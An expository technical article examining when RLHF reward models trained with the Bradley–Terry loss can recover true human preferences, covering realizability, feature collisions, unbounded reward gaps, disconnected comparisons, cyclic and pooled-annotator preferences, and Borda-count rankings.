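# How expressive a reward model must be to recover human preferences, and how far real reward models fall short

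## Reward models and the theorem that they recover preferences

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. Developers build one to make a language model better at producing something that people can recognise but cannot easily define with a formula, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary. To provide training data, annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is often easier and more reliable than scoring each response. Training then adjusts the network until its scores account for many thousands of these choices.

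There is a theoretical reason to expect this to work. Suppose annotators choose according to some underlying score function, the true reward. If the reward model is "sufficiently expressive" and has enough comparisons to learn from, its scores should converge to the true reward, apart from an additive constant. Much depends on what "sufficiently expressive" means, but one of the clearest statements of the result omits this condition.

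### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fine-tune a language model on example answers, collect human comparisons of its outputs, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. In this last stage, the language model is called the policy, and the model it starts from is called the reference policy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied this method to summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to general instructions. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking of nine responses yielded 36 pairs.

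The reward model usually starts as a language model. Ouyang and colleagues removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into next-word probabilities, and trained the network to output one number instead. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the usual replacement is a small linear layer that computes this number from the internal state at the last token of the response. The convergence theorems concern these scalar reward models. *RRC* (2026) contrasts them with generative reward models, which write out a judgement in words.

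Annotators disagree, so the scores have to predict probabilities and not just verdicts. (The labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.) The standard link between scores and probabilities is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. Each response has a strength $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, and its chance of winning is its share of the pair's total strength:

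$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(A)}$ gives the second form, in which $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Solving for the score gap gives the log odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. People don't necessarily choose this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the formula as a local approximation to a more complicated process.

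### What the loss measures

For each recorded choice, with winner $w$ and loser $l$, training charges the network a cross-entropy loss of $-\ln \sigma(r(w) - r(l))$. This is logistic regression on score differences. To see what happens when the loss falls, take a single pair. Let $p$ be the probability that annotators choose A, and $q = \sigma(r(A)-r(B))$ the probability that the reward model gives to that choice. A label for A costs $-\ln q$ and a label for B costs $-\ln(1-q)$, so the expected loss is

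$$L = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

Adding and subtracting $p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ and regrouping gives

$$L = \underbrace{-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)}_{\text{entropy of the label}} \;+\; \underbrace{p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}}_{\text{KL divergence from } p \text{ to } q}.$$

The entropy depends only on the annotators, so changing the network's weights does not affect it. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $q = p$. Its average over all the pairs that annotators might see is the preference KL, which goes to zero in the theorems. Minimising the expected loss is therefore equivalent to minimising the preference KL.

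Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A. The matching score gap is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4 = 1.386$, and the entropy is $-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 = 0.500$ nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). A perfect reward model still has an expected loss of 0.500 on this pair, and other score gaps do worse:

| Score gap, A minus B | Model's probability for A | Expected loss (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
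|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| 1.386 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.649 | 0.148 |

The last three rows all rank A above B, so all three would agree with a randomly chosen annotator 80% of the time, and only the divergence distinguishes them. Recovering the true reward therefore requires much more than predicting which response wins. It is also harder to verify, because the entropy of real annotators' preferences is unknown. A loss of 0.513 is nearly perfect on this pair, but if 90% of people preferred A, the entropy would be 0.325 and the same loss would mean a divergence of 0.188.

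### Why a constant remains free

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Scores of 1.386 and 0 therefore predict the same choices as scores of 101.386 and 100, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two pairs. Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt without changing the predictions. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent when they differ by a function of the prompt alone, and prove that equivalent rewards imply the same choice probabilities and the same optimal policy. The unknown constants are therefore harmless for RLHF, but they prevent comparisons across prompts, so a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another don't show which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting all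 scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

### A different KL divergence in policy training

RLHF involves another KL divergence, which is easy to confuse with the preference KL. When developers train the policy $\pi$ against the reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),$$

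where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. This policy KL compares two language models over all the responses they might write. It starts at zero, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, and it normally grows during training. The preference KL compares annotators with a reward model on a choice between two responses, and a well-fitted reward model has a low one however far the policy later moves.

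Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, does not use a separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution, $\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO therefore trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with the scaled log-ratio as an implicit reward. The loss has the same form as before, so it still matters whether the network can express the true reward.

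### Theorem 1 and its proof

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) give a compact version of the recovery result in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. They assume that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution $p^*$ over responses and picks A over B with probability $p^*(A)/(p^*(A)+p^*(B))$. This is the Luce choice rule from psychology, and it is the Bradley–Terry model with $\ln p^*$ as the true reward. They omit the prompt to simplify the notation, so the reward has a single free constant.

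Their Theorem 1 makes these assumptions:

- $p^*$ is a probability distribution with support $\mathcal{S}$, the set of possible responses.
- The distribution $q(x_A, x_B)$ that supplies pairs to the annotator gives every pair in $\mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{S}$ a positive probability.
- The annotator follows the Luce choice rule, and the reward model makes its predictions with the Bradley–Terry formula.

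The preference KL reaches its global minimum when $e^{r(x)} \propto p^*(x)$ for every $x$ in $\mathcal{S}$, or equivalently when $r(x) = \ln p^*(x) + C$ for some constant $C$.

The proof takes a few lines. An average of non-negative divergences is zero only if every one of them is zero, given that every pair has positive probability. The two choice probabilities must then agree on every pair, and because the logistic function never takes the same value twice, the score gaps must agree as well:

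$$r(x_A) - r(x_B) = \ln p^*(x_A) - \ln p^*(x_B).$$

Moving terms across gives $r(x_A) - \ln p^*(x_A) = r(x_B) - \ln p^*(x_B)$. Now hold $x_A$ fixed and let $x_B$ run over all of $\mathcal{S}$. The right-hand side can never change, so the difference between the learned score and the true one is a constant. (The lemma behind the theorem also requires both score functions to be injective, meaning that no two responses ever tie. The proof makes no use of this, and ties do no harm.)

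Recovering $p^*$ depends heavily on the assumed choice rule. A pool of annotators with opposed tastes may produce choice probabilities that no single $p^*$ can match. Even a single annotator who follows a logistic rule could be noisier or steadier than the formula implies. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, note that recovering $p^*$ exactly requires knowing both the type and level of noise in the choices. If the annotator responds to $\ln p^*$ divided by some noise scale $s$, the fitted score converges to $\frac{1}{s}\ln p^*$, and exponentiating it gives a flattened or sharpened copy of the distribution. The score still predicts every choice correctly, so the unknown scale matters only to someone who wants $p^*$ itself.

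### Where the network's capacity enters

None of the assumptions is about the network. Dumoulin and colleagues write the score as $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for the trainable weights, but their proof treats it as an arbitrary function from responses to numbers. One such function equals $\ln p^*$, so the minimum is zero. The theorem identifies that minimum, but to conclude that a trained network attains it, one must also assume that some setting of $\phi$ produces $\ln p^*$ up to a constant and that training finds this setting.

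For example, suppose a reward model scores a response by multiplying its length by a single trainable weight. If A and B are equally long, they get the same score whatever the weight, so the model predicts 50%. For the pair in the table, its divergence from the annotators' preferences would stay at 0.193 nats however many comparisons it trained on. Theorem 1 would still be true, because a score function with zero divergence would still exist, but this model could not produce it.

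Dumoulin and colleagues warn that their results hold in the limit of infinite data, and that the existence of a global minimiser does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach it. These warnings do not cover networks for which no setting of the weights gives zero divergence. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) states the missing assumption explicitly. It assumes that the true reward is a linear function of fixed, known features of the prompt and response, and fits a model from the same linear family. This ensures that the model can represent the true reward, as the convergence result requires, but it is a strong assumption about human preferences.

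The omission is common in older statistical theory. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, observe that classical results on the consistency of ranking typically let the learner use any measurable function, which in practice means any function. They add that these guarantees do not carry over to a restricted family, such as the neural networks of a given architecture. The DPO paper has a similar gap. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the implicit reward can represent every class of equivalent rewards for "some model" $\pi$, but a transformer of fixed size may not be able to represent that model.

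### A simulation with a known target

Dumoulin and colleagues also ran the procedure on a problem small enough to plot. The "responses" were numbers between −10 and 10. The annotator's implicit preference distribution had a narrow peak at −2.5 with 40% of the probability and a broader one at 2.5 with 60%. They drew 32,768 pairs uniformly from the interval, simulated a choice for each pair with the Luce rule, and trained a network with four hidden layers of width 64 for 8,192 steps. Once exponentiated and rescaled to integrate to one, the learned score was close to the true distribution at both peaks. When plotted without the rescaling, the two curves were a constant distance apart, as the theorem predicts.

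In such a simulation, the experimenter knows the true reward and can compare the learned one with it directly, which nobody can do with human annotators. The result shows that the minimum in Theorem 1 is within practical reach of an ordinary network with ordinary training in at least one case. But the setting satisfies every condition at once. The choice rule is correct by construction, the pairs cover the whole interval evenly, and a network with roughly 12,700 weights has ample capacity to fit a curve with two humps. This success therefore doesn't show how much capacity the task needed, or what would have happened with less. The comparison is also by eye, from plotted curves, so it gives no figure for the remaining divergence.

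Dumoulin and colleagues also ran an experiment on text, again with 32,768 comparisons. The space of possible responses was much larger, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and sequences of up to 50 tokens allow about $10^{224}$ of them. They found it interesting that human feedback steers language models reasonably well with so little data, and offered two explanations. The first is that natural language may occupy a small and regular part of that space, which a pretrained model already samples well, so far fewer comparisons suffice. The second is that the reward model may remain far from the annotator's preferences and still push the policy in a useful direction. If the second explanation is right, an improved policy is poor evidence that its reward model is close to the true reward.

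## Conditions for the divergence to reach zero

Work on reward learning often leaves the network's capacity vague. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), for instance, proposes to solve the fitting problem approximately with a "sufficiently large function class for r such as a neural network". The proofs require more than size. Even with unlimited data and training that always finds the best available weights, the preference KL can reach zero only if the annotators' choices have Bradley–Terry form, the model class contains the true reward, the network's input features distinguish responses that differ in reward, and every reward gap is finite. Even then, a divergence of zero identifies the true reward only if the compared pairs link all the responses to one another.

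### The choices have Bradley–Terry form

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out when a score function can reproduce a given set of choices. They start from the records themselves. Each record contains a prompt $x$, a winner and a loser, and $P(x,y,y')$ is the probability of a record in which $y$ beats $y'$. Their Proposition 4.2 states that some score function matches all the choice probabilities if and only if there is a strictly positive function $h$ such that

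$$\text{odds that } y \text{ beats } y' \;=\; \frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y')}$$

for every pair that annotators might see. The odds are $P(x,y,y')$ divided by the probability of the opposite record, in which $y'$ beats $y$. Under the Bradley–Terry model they are $e^{r(x,y)-r(x,y')}$, so $h = e^{r}$ satisfies the equation. In the other direction, given such an $h$, the score function is $r = \ln h$.

Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 4 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 8 to 1, or 88.9% of the time. With any other figure, no scalar reward fits all three pairs, even if most annotators rank the responses in the same order. Cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are the most extreme violation. Training still converges in these cases, but *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the resulting scores depend on both what annotators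 value and which pairs they compared.

Violations can also be slight. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that each annotator adds a personal bias to the true value of each response and picks the higher total. If the difference between two biases has a logistic distribution, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If it has a normal distribution, they follow an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Suppose Thurstone's model holds, and A's true value exceeds B's, and B's exceeds C's, by one standard deviation of that difference. Then A beats B and B beats C 84.1% of the time, which is odds of 5.30 to 1. A Bradley–Terry model that matches both pairs multiplies these odds, so it predicts that A beats C 96.6% of the time. The actual figure is 97.7%, and the divergence on this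 third pair is only about 0.002 nats.

A different formula would remove even that error. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows any increasing function to turn score gaps into probabilities, as long as the reward model uses the same function as the annotators.

Pukdee and colleagues' Theorem 4.4 gives a second route to Bradley–Terry form, through the way the data came about. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the winner comes from one distribution $p_+$ and the loser, independently, from another distribution $p_-$. Then $P(x,y,y')$ is proportional to $p_+(y\mid x)\,p_-(y'\mid x)$. Dividing by the same expression with the responses swapped gives the required factorisation, and the score is

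$$r(x,y) = \ln\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

A developer can make winners and losers independent by using one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. The theorem also has a partial converse. If the choice probabilities have Bradley–Terry form, some distribution with independent winners and losers produces the same probabilities.

Pukdee and colleagues suggest using this result as a diagnostic. If someone made each winner by editing the loser, the two are strongly dependent, and the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for that dataset. But dependence alone doesn't prove the model wrong. In ordinary annotation, a poor response wins mostly against another poor one, so winners and losers are dependent even if every annotator follows the model exactly. Showing a violation requires checking whether the odds multiply.

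### The model class contains the true reward

This condition is easy to overlook, as a corollary by Pukdee and colleagues shows. Corollary 5.3 states that if the choices have Bradley–Terry form, the score function that minimises the expected loss reproduces the choice probabilities on almost every comparison in the data. The proof goes directly from the existence of a matching score function to the existence of network weights $\theta^*$ that produce it, which is valid only if the model class contains that function. Corollary 5.4 makes the requirement explicit by assuming that the model class includes a suitable $\theta^*$.

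A reward that differs from the true reward only by a constant for each prompt works equally well, unless a developer needs an absolute level of reward. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) studies policies that must give a protected group at least some minimum average reward. Adding a constant for each prompt leaves the group's preferences unchanged but can move a policy's average reward above or below that minimum. The minimum must therefore be defined relative to a fixed zero point or as an improvement over the reference policy.

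Universal approximation theorems support approximate realizability. They state, roughly, that for any continuous function on a bounded domain and any tolerance, some neural network stays within that tolerance everywhere. If every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward, every score gap is within $2\varepsilon$ of the true gap. The divergence on a pair is at most one eighth of the squared error in the gap, because the slope of the logistic function never exceeds one quarter. The preference KL is therefore at most $(2\varepsilon)^2/8 = \varepsilon^2/2$. For example, if every score is within 0.1 of the true reward, the preference KL is at most 0.005 nats.

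Larger and larger networks can therefore bring the preference KL arbitrarily close to zero. But the network size needed depends on how close to zero the KL must be, and a developer trains one network of fixed size. The lowest divergence that network can reach may be well above zero, and more data will not reduce it.

There is also an intermediate case, in which a fixed architecture can get arbitrarily close to zero but no setting of its weights attains it. Take a network with one input $z$ and two hidden units that apply the tanh function. For any $h > 0$ it can compute

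$$\frac{\tanh((1+h)z) - \tanh(z)}{h}.$$

As $h$ shrinks, this approaches $z/\cosh^2 z$, which no choice of weights produces exactly. Meanwhile the output weights, $1/h$ and $-1/h$, grow without limit. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes the lack of a best approximation as typical of neural networks with a fixed architecture. *Best k-layer neural network approximations* (2019) shows that this can happen even on a finite sample, by constructing a network with 12 weights and a dataset of six points for which no best fit exists. Capping the weights restores a best fit, as *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020) explains, but it stops the network from getting arbitrarily close to the target.

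For a reward model, this distinction matters less than whether the floor is low or high. *LEASE* (2024), a method for learning from a fixed set of comparisons, assumes only that the class contains a reward function that can "well-approximate" the true one. This is more plausible for a large network than exact realizability, but it supports only a small preference KL, not a KL of zero.

### The features keep apart responses that differ in reward

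Suppose that a reward model receives each response as an embedding, a list of numbers that another network has computed from the text. If two responses have identical embeddings, they get identical scores, whatever the later layers do. Let the true reward gap between them be 2, so annotators pick the better one with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. The reward model predicts 0.5, and the divergence is

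$$0.881\ln\frac{0.881}{0.5} + 0.119\ln\frac{0.119}{0.5} = 0.328 \text{ nats}.$$

It stays there however much data the model trains on and however many layers a developer adds after the embedding. Strictly speaking, the class does not contain the true reward in this case, but the remedy is different because the developer has to change the features. The problem is also easy to miss in an average. If one comparison in a hundred involves such a pair, it adds only 0.003 nats to the preference KL.

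Exact collisions, where different inputs produce the same internal state, are unlikely in a standard transformer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, with randomly initialised weights and smooth activation functions, collisions almost surely don't occur at the last token, where a reward model usually computes its score. It also proves that gradient descent preserves this property, and reports no collisions in billions of tests on six language models. One can still create collisions deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding, and the proof doesn't cover rounding to lower precision. The proof also assumes that the whole input fits in the context window. If the software truncates long responses, two that differ only in the removed part become the same input.

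Distinct embeddings are necessary, but they may not be enough. A final linear layer with weight vector $w$ gives two responses a score gap of $w\cdot\delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference between their embeddings. The gap is at most the length of $w$ times the length of $\delta$, so if the embeddings are 0.01 apart, a gap of 2 requires $w$ to have length at least 200. If the length of $w$ is capped at 10, the gap is at most 0.1 and the divergence is at least 0.291 nats, hardly better than with identical embeddings. Such caps are standard in the theory, including the theorems of Zhu and colleagues and of Latham and Moharrami.

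The arrangement of the embeddings matters as well as the distance between them. If the embedding of B lies exactly halfway between those of A and C, a linear layer must give B the average of their scores. It could not represent true rewards of 0, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, even though the three embeddings are different and a nonlinear layer could fit those rewards.

### Reward gaps are finite

If every annotator prefers a correct sum to an incorrect one, the preference probability is 1, which the logistic function reaches only at an infinite score gap. When the correct sum scores higher by $g$, the divergence is $-\ln\sigma(g) = \ln(1+e^{-g})$. This is 0.127 nats at a gap of 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. The divergence keeps falling as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so a wider gap always lowers the expected loss.

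Pukdee and colleagues' factorisation excludes such cases by requiring $h$ to be strictly positive, since unanimous preferences would make the odds infinite. The same problem arises in data made by editing if the edited version always wins. Unanimous choices also establish the order of the responses but not how much better one is than another. If A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, then scores of 20, 10 and 0 and scores of 30, 10 and 0 both leave a divergence of less than 0.0001 nats on every pair.

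Most theorems deal with this by assuming bounded rewards. Zhan and colleagues require every reward function in the class to lie between 0 and some maximum. With a maximum of 5, the highest possible preference probability is $\sigma(5)$, or 99.3%.

Large gaps can also produce a large divergence when they are wrong. If annotators are evenly split on a pair and the reward model gives it a gap of 20, the divergence is 9.3 nats, and it grows without limit as the gap grows. A few confident mistakes could therefore dominate the average. For this reason, Sun and colleagues use a truncated KL divergence, which puts a fixed cap on the logarithm of the ratio between the true and predicted probabilities. Their theorem shows convergence to zero for this truncated divergence only.

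### The compared pairs link all responses

Theorem 1 of Dumoulin and colleagues assumes that annotators might see any pair of responses, but recovery only requires a chain of comparisons between any two responses. If annotators compare A with B and B with C, adding those two score gaps gives the gap between A and C. For ten responses to one prompt, nine well-chosen pairs out of a possible 45 are enough.

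Without such a chain, a preference KL of zero can coexist with badly wrong scores. Suppose annotators compare A with B, and C with D, but never compare a response in one group with a response in the other:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Learned reward | 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |

The learned reward gives the right gap of 1 within each group, so it predicts every observed choice perfectly. But it ranks the best response, C, below both A and B. Subtracting any other number from the scores of both C and D would leave the fit unchanged. Pukdee and colleagues' corollaries allow for this, because they guarantee correct probabilities only on the pairs that annotators compare.

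A restricted model class can supply the missing link. Suppose the reward is a single weight multiplied by the number of correct facts in the response, and A, B, C and D contain 1, 0, 3 and 2 correct facts. Comparing A with B is then enough to set the weight to 1, which determines all four scores up to a constant. For linear rewards, the feature differences between compared responses must span the feature space. Latham and Moharrami explicitly assume this. If a direction is missing, a developer can change the weights along it without altering any predicted choice in those comparisons.

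A larger class of reward functions is more likely to contain the true reward, but it also contains more functions that fit all the compared pairs perfectly and differ everywhere else. This ambiguity is normal in reward modelling because, as Sun and colleagues point out, each response typically appears in only one comparison. $N$ responses then yield $N/2$ isolated pairs, connected only by the structure of the network. How well the pairs are connected also affects how quickly error falls with finite data. Sun and colleagues argue for also comparing responses to different prompts. With enough of these comparisons, the separate constants for each prompt would reduce to a single constant for the whole dataset.

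### Why a parameter count cannot settle the question

Whether a model is expressive enough depends on the true reward as well as on the model. In the example with correct facts, one parameter is enough for any number of responses. Zhu and colleagues' linear model needs only one parameter for each feature. A model whose only input is the length of the response cannot distinguish two responses of equal length, even with a billion parameters. If the true rewards of such a pair differ by 2, the model's divergence is 0.328 nats, the same as with identical embeddings.

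At the other extreme, a reward can have no pattern and be an arbitrary table with a separate entry for each response. Reproducing such a table takes roughly one free number per response, whatever the architecture. A network with 7 billion 16-bit weights stores 112 billion bits, so it can produce at most $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ different score functions. There are $2^n$ ways to label $n$ responses as good or bad, so if there are more than 112 billion possible responses, the network can't reproduce every labelling, let alone every table of scores. The text experiment by Dumoulin and colleagues allowed far more responses than that.

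No practical network can therefore represent every conceivable reward. Realizability assumes that human preferences have a pattern that this particular architecture can represent.

### How published theorems state the condition

Theorists have made that assumption in several ways:

| Form | What the true reward must be | Used or discussed by | What remains to be justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Any table of finite scores | Pukdee and colleagues; Sun and colleagues | That there are few enough items to compare each one many times |
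| Linear | A weighted sum of known features | Zhu and colleagues; Latham and Moharrami | That the features capture everything people care about, in a linear way |
| Smooth | A smooth function of a known embedding | Sun and colleagues | That the embedding loses nothing relevant and nearby responses have similar rewards |
| Contains the truth | Any member of the chosen class | Zhan and colleagues; Pukdee and colleagues | That the chosen network's class really includes the reward |
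| Contains a close approximation | Near some member of the class | *LEASE* | How near |

The tabular form places the fewest restrictions on preferences, and it works well for ranking a small number of competitors. Sun and colleagues give the example of a public chatbot leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. The table cannot score new text, because it has no entry for a response that nobody has compared.

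The linear form is much easier to analyse, but it simplifies how developers train reward models. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT's features can change during reward training, and say they hold them fixed to simplify the theory. The features may come from a complicated network, as long as that network is frozen. Latham and Moharrami caution that fitting a linear layer to such features doesn't show that the true reward is linear in them, and that their error bounds don't automatically extend to networks whose layers all train together.

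Sun and colleagues assume that the true reward is a smooth, rather than linear, function of a fixed embedding, and fit a multilayer network on top of that embedding. Because they assume the reward is a function of the embedding, the identical-embedding problem cannot arise. But no network of fixed size can represent every smooth function, so the network has to grow with the data for the bound to reach zero for all such functions.

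Zhan and colleagues' version is the most general and the least informative. They assume that the true reward $r^*$ belongs to the chosen class $\mathcal{G}_r$, written $r^* \in \mathcal{G}_r$, where the class may consist of neural networks. The proof requires exactly this, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether a given network qualifies.

The alternative is to drop the assumption and account for the error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) assumes a linear reward, but notes that its analysis can handle other rewards if one adds an approximation-error term and carries it through to the final bound. Latham and Moharrami point out that this error need not vanish as the number of comparisons grows.

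## Preferences that no scalar reward can fit

When annotators' choices don't fit a Bradley–Terry model, the preference KL stays above zero even if the reward model can assign any number to any response. The examples below assume a reward model with this unlimited capacity.

### A cycle of three responses

Suppose annotators compare three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, and see each pair equally often. A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time. The odds around this cycle multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, but the odds from any set of scores would multiply to 1, so no scores can fit these preferences exactly.

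The best inexact fit gives A, B and C equal scores. The reward model then predicts 50% for each pair, and the preference KL is 0.193 nats. Renaming the responses in order (A becomes B, B becomes C, C becomes A) leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the scores $(a,b,c)$, $(b,c,a)$ and $(c,a,b)$ all have the same expected loss. Because the expected loss is a convex function of the scores, averaging these three sets of scores cannot increase it, and the average gives every response the score $(a+b+c)/3$. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C would predict the winner correctly in two of the three pairs, but the confident mistake on the third would raise the preference KL to 0.417 nats. The argument depends only on the three scores, so it holds for a network of any size.

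A group can produce a cycle even if each member is consistent. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, give the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. A third of people rank the responses A, B, C; a third rank them B, C, A; and a third rank them C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Equal scores are again optimal, and the preference KL is 0.057 nats. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that three labellers are enough to create such a cycle.

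Two-thirds is also the largest majority that a cycle can have on all three pairs if every annotator is consistent. Anyone who ranks A, B and C consistently agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three probabilities add up to at most 2. In the 80% cycle they add up to 2.4, so some annotators must be inconsistent, perhaps because they judge one pair on accuracy, another on brevity and the third on tone.

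Scores can fail to fit preferences even without a cycle, as the earlier example with Thurstone's model showed. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* models annotators who notice some differences more easily than others, so the log odds for each pair are the true reward gap multiplied by an attention factor. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and annotators give full attention to A against B and to B against C, but half attention to A against C. The log odds are then 1 for all three pairs. Every majority favours the better response, yet no scores fit, because a gap of 1 between A and B and another between B and C require a gap of 2 between A and C. The misfit is small here, about 0.011 nats with the best scores. But the paper constructs a case with more uneven attention in which every majority is correct and the best-fitting scores still rank B above A.

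### Annotators with opposite tastes

Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two annotators who disagreed about coffee temperature. They reused the two-peaked distribution from their earlier simulation, treating its numbers as temperatures and giving each peak to a different annotator. One liked iced coffee, at around −2.5, and the other liked hot coffee, at around 2.5. For each pair of coffees, they picked the iced-coffee drinker with probability 40% and the hot-coffee drinker with probability 60%, and did not record which annotator made the comparison. Each annotator followed the Luce rule exactly.

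Dumoulin and colleagues then fitted a model that assumes a single annotator. It put most of its probability on lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes. The distributions in the simulation show why:

| Choice | One annotator who likes both iced and hot | Two annotators with opposite tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Iced (−2.5) over lukewarm (0) | 98% | 40% |
| Hot (2.5) over lukewarm (0) | 96% | 57% |

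A hot-coffee drinker prefers lukewarm coffee to iced, and an iced-coffee drinker prefers lukewarm coffee to hot. Pooling their strong, opposed preferences therefore produces data much like that of a single annotator who barely cares about temperature. A network with the same hidden layers had recovered both peaks when one annotator liked both hot and iced coffee, so capacity was not the problem.

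The same thing happened when Dumoulin and colleagues experimented on text. They trained three transformer language models on sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark: one on all sentences under 50 tokens, one on sentences of up to 20 tokens, and one on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. The "short" and "long" models served as annotators, comparing pairs of sentences from the first model, which was then tuned on their choices. Those choices depended on log-probability per token. If the log-probability had not been divided by length, even the "long" annotator would have preferred short sentences about 97% of the time, because every extra token lowers a sentence's total probability.

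They built two datasets from these pairs. In one, a coin flip decided which of the two annotators made each choice. In the other, a single annotator made every choice, with an implicit preference distribution that was an equal mixture of the two annotators' distributions and so favored both short and long sentences. After tuning on the single annotator's choices, the language model wrote mostly short and long sentences. After tuning on the two annotators' choices, it wrote medium-length sentences far more often than either of them would. These annotators were artificial and their tastes hardly overlapped, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it happens with people.

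### What the fitted scores rank

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general account of what the fitted scores mean when annotators differ. It defines hidden context as anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or what instructions they had. The fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a response's average probability of beating each alternative (Theorem 3.1). The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

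An equation in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* gives a quick way to see this. With $m$ responses, the best scores satisfy

$$W(x) = \lambda\, r(x) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y}\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big),$$

where $W(x)$ is the average win rate of $x$ in the data and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the scores finite. If $r(a) > r(b)$, every term on the right is larger for $a$ than for $b$, so $a$ must also have the higher win rate.

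The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and minimisation over all possible score functions on a finite set of responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would use a restricted class such as a neural network, but set this aside for the theory. The Borda ranking is therefore what a reward model with unlimited capacity learns. (A restricted class need not follow it, and linear rewards can violate other voting principles too.)

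A high Borda count does not always mean a high average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 20% of users have low incomes and value the information at 20, while the other 80% find it a slight nuisance, worth −1, its average value is 3.2, but 80% of users choose the response without it. They also ran a simulation in which the options were numbers $a$ between 0 and 1. Everyone valued options below 0.8 at $a$. Options from 0.8 upwards were worth either $2a$ or zero, with equal probability, so their average value was still $a$. An option at 0.9 therefore has a higher average value than one at 0.79, but it wins only about 50% of its comparisons, while the one at 0.79 wins 89%. The fitted scores closely matched the Borda count, not the average value.

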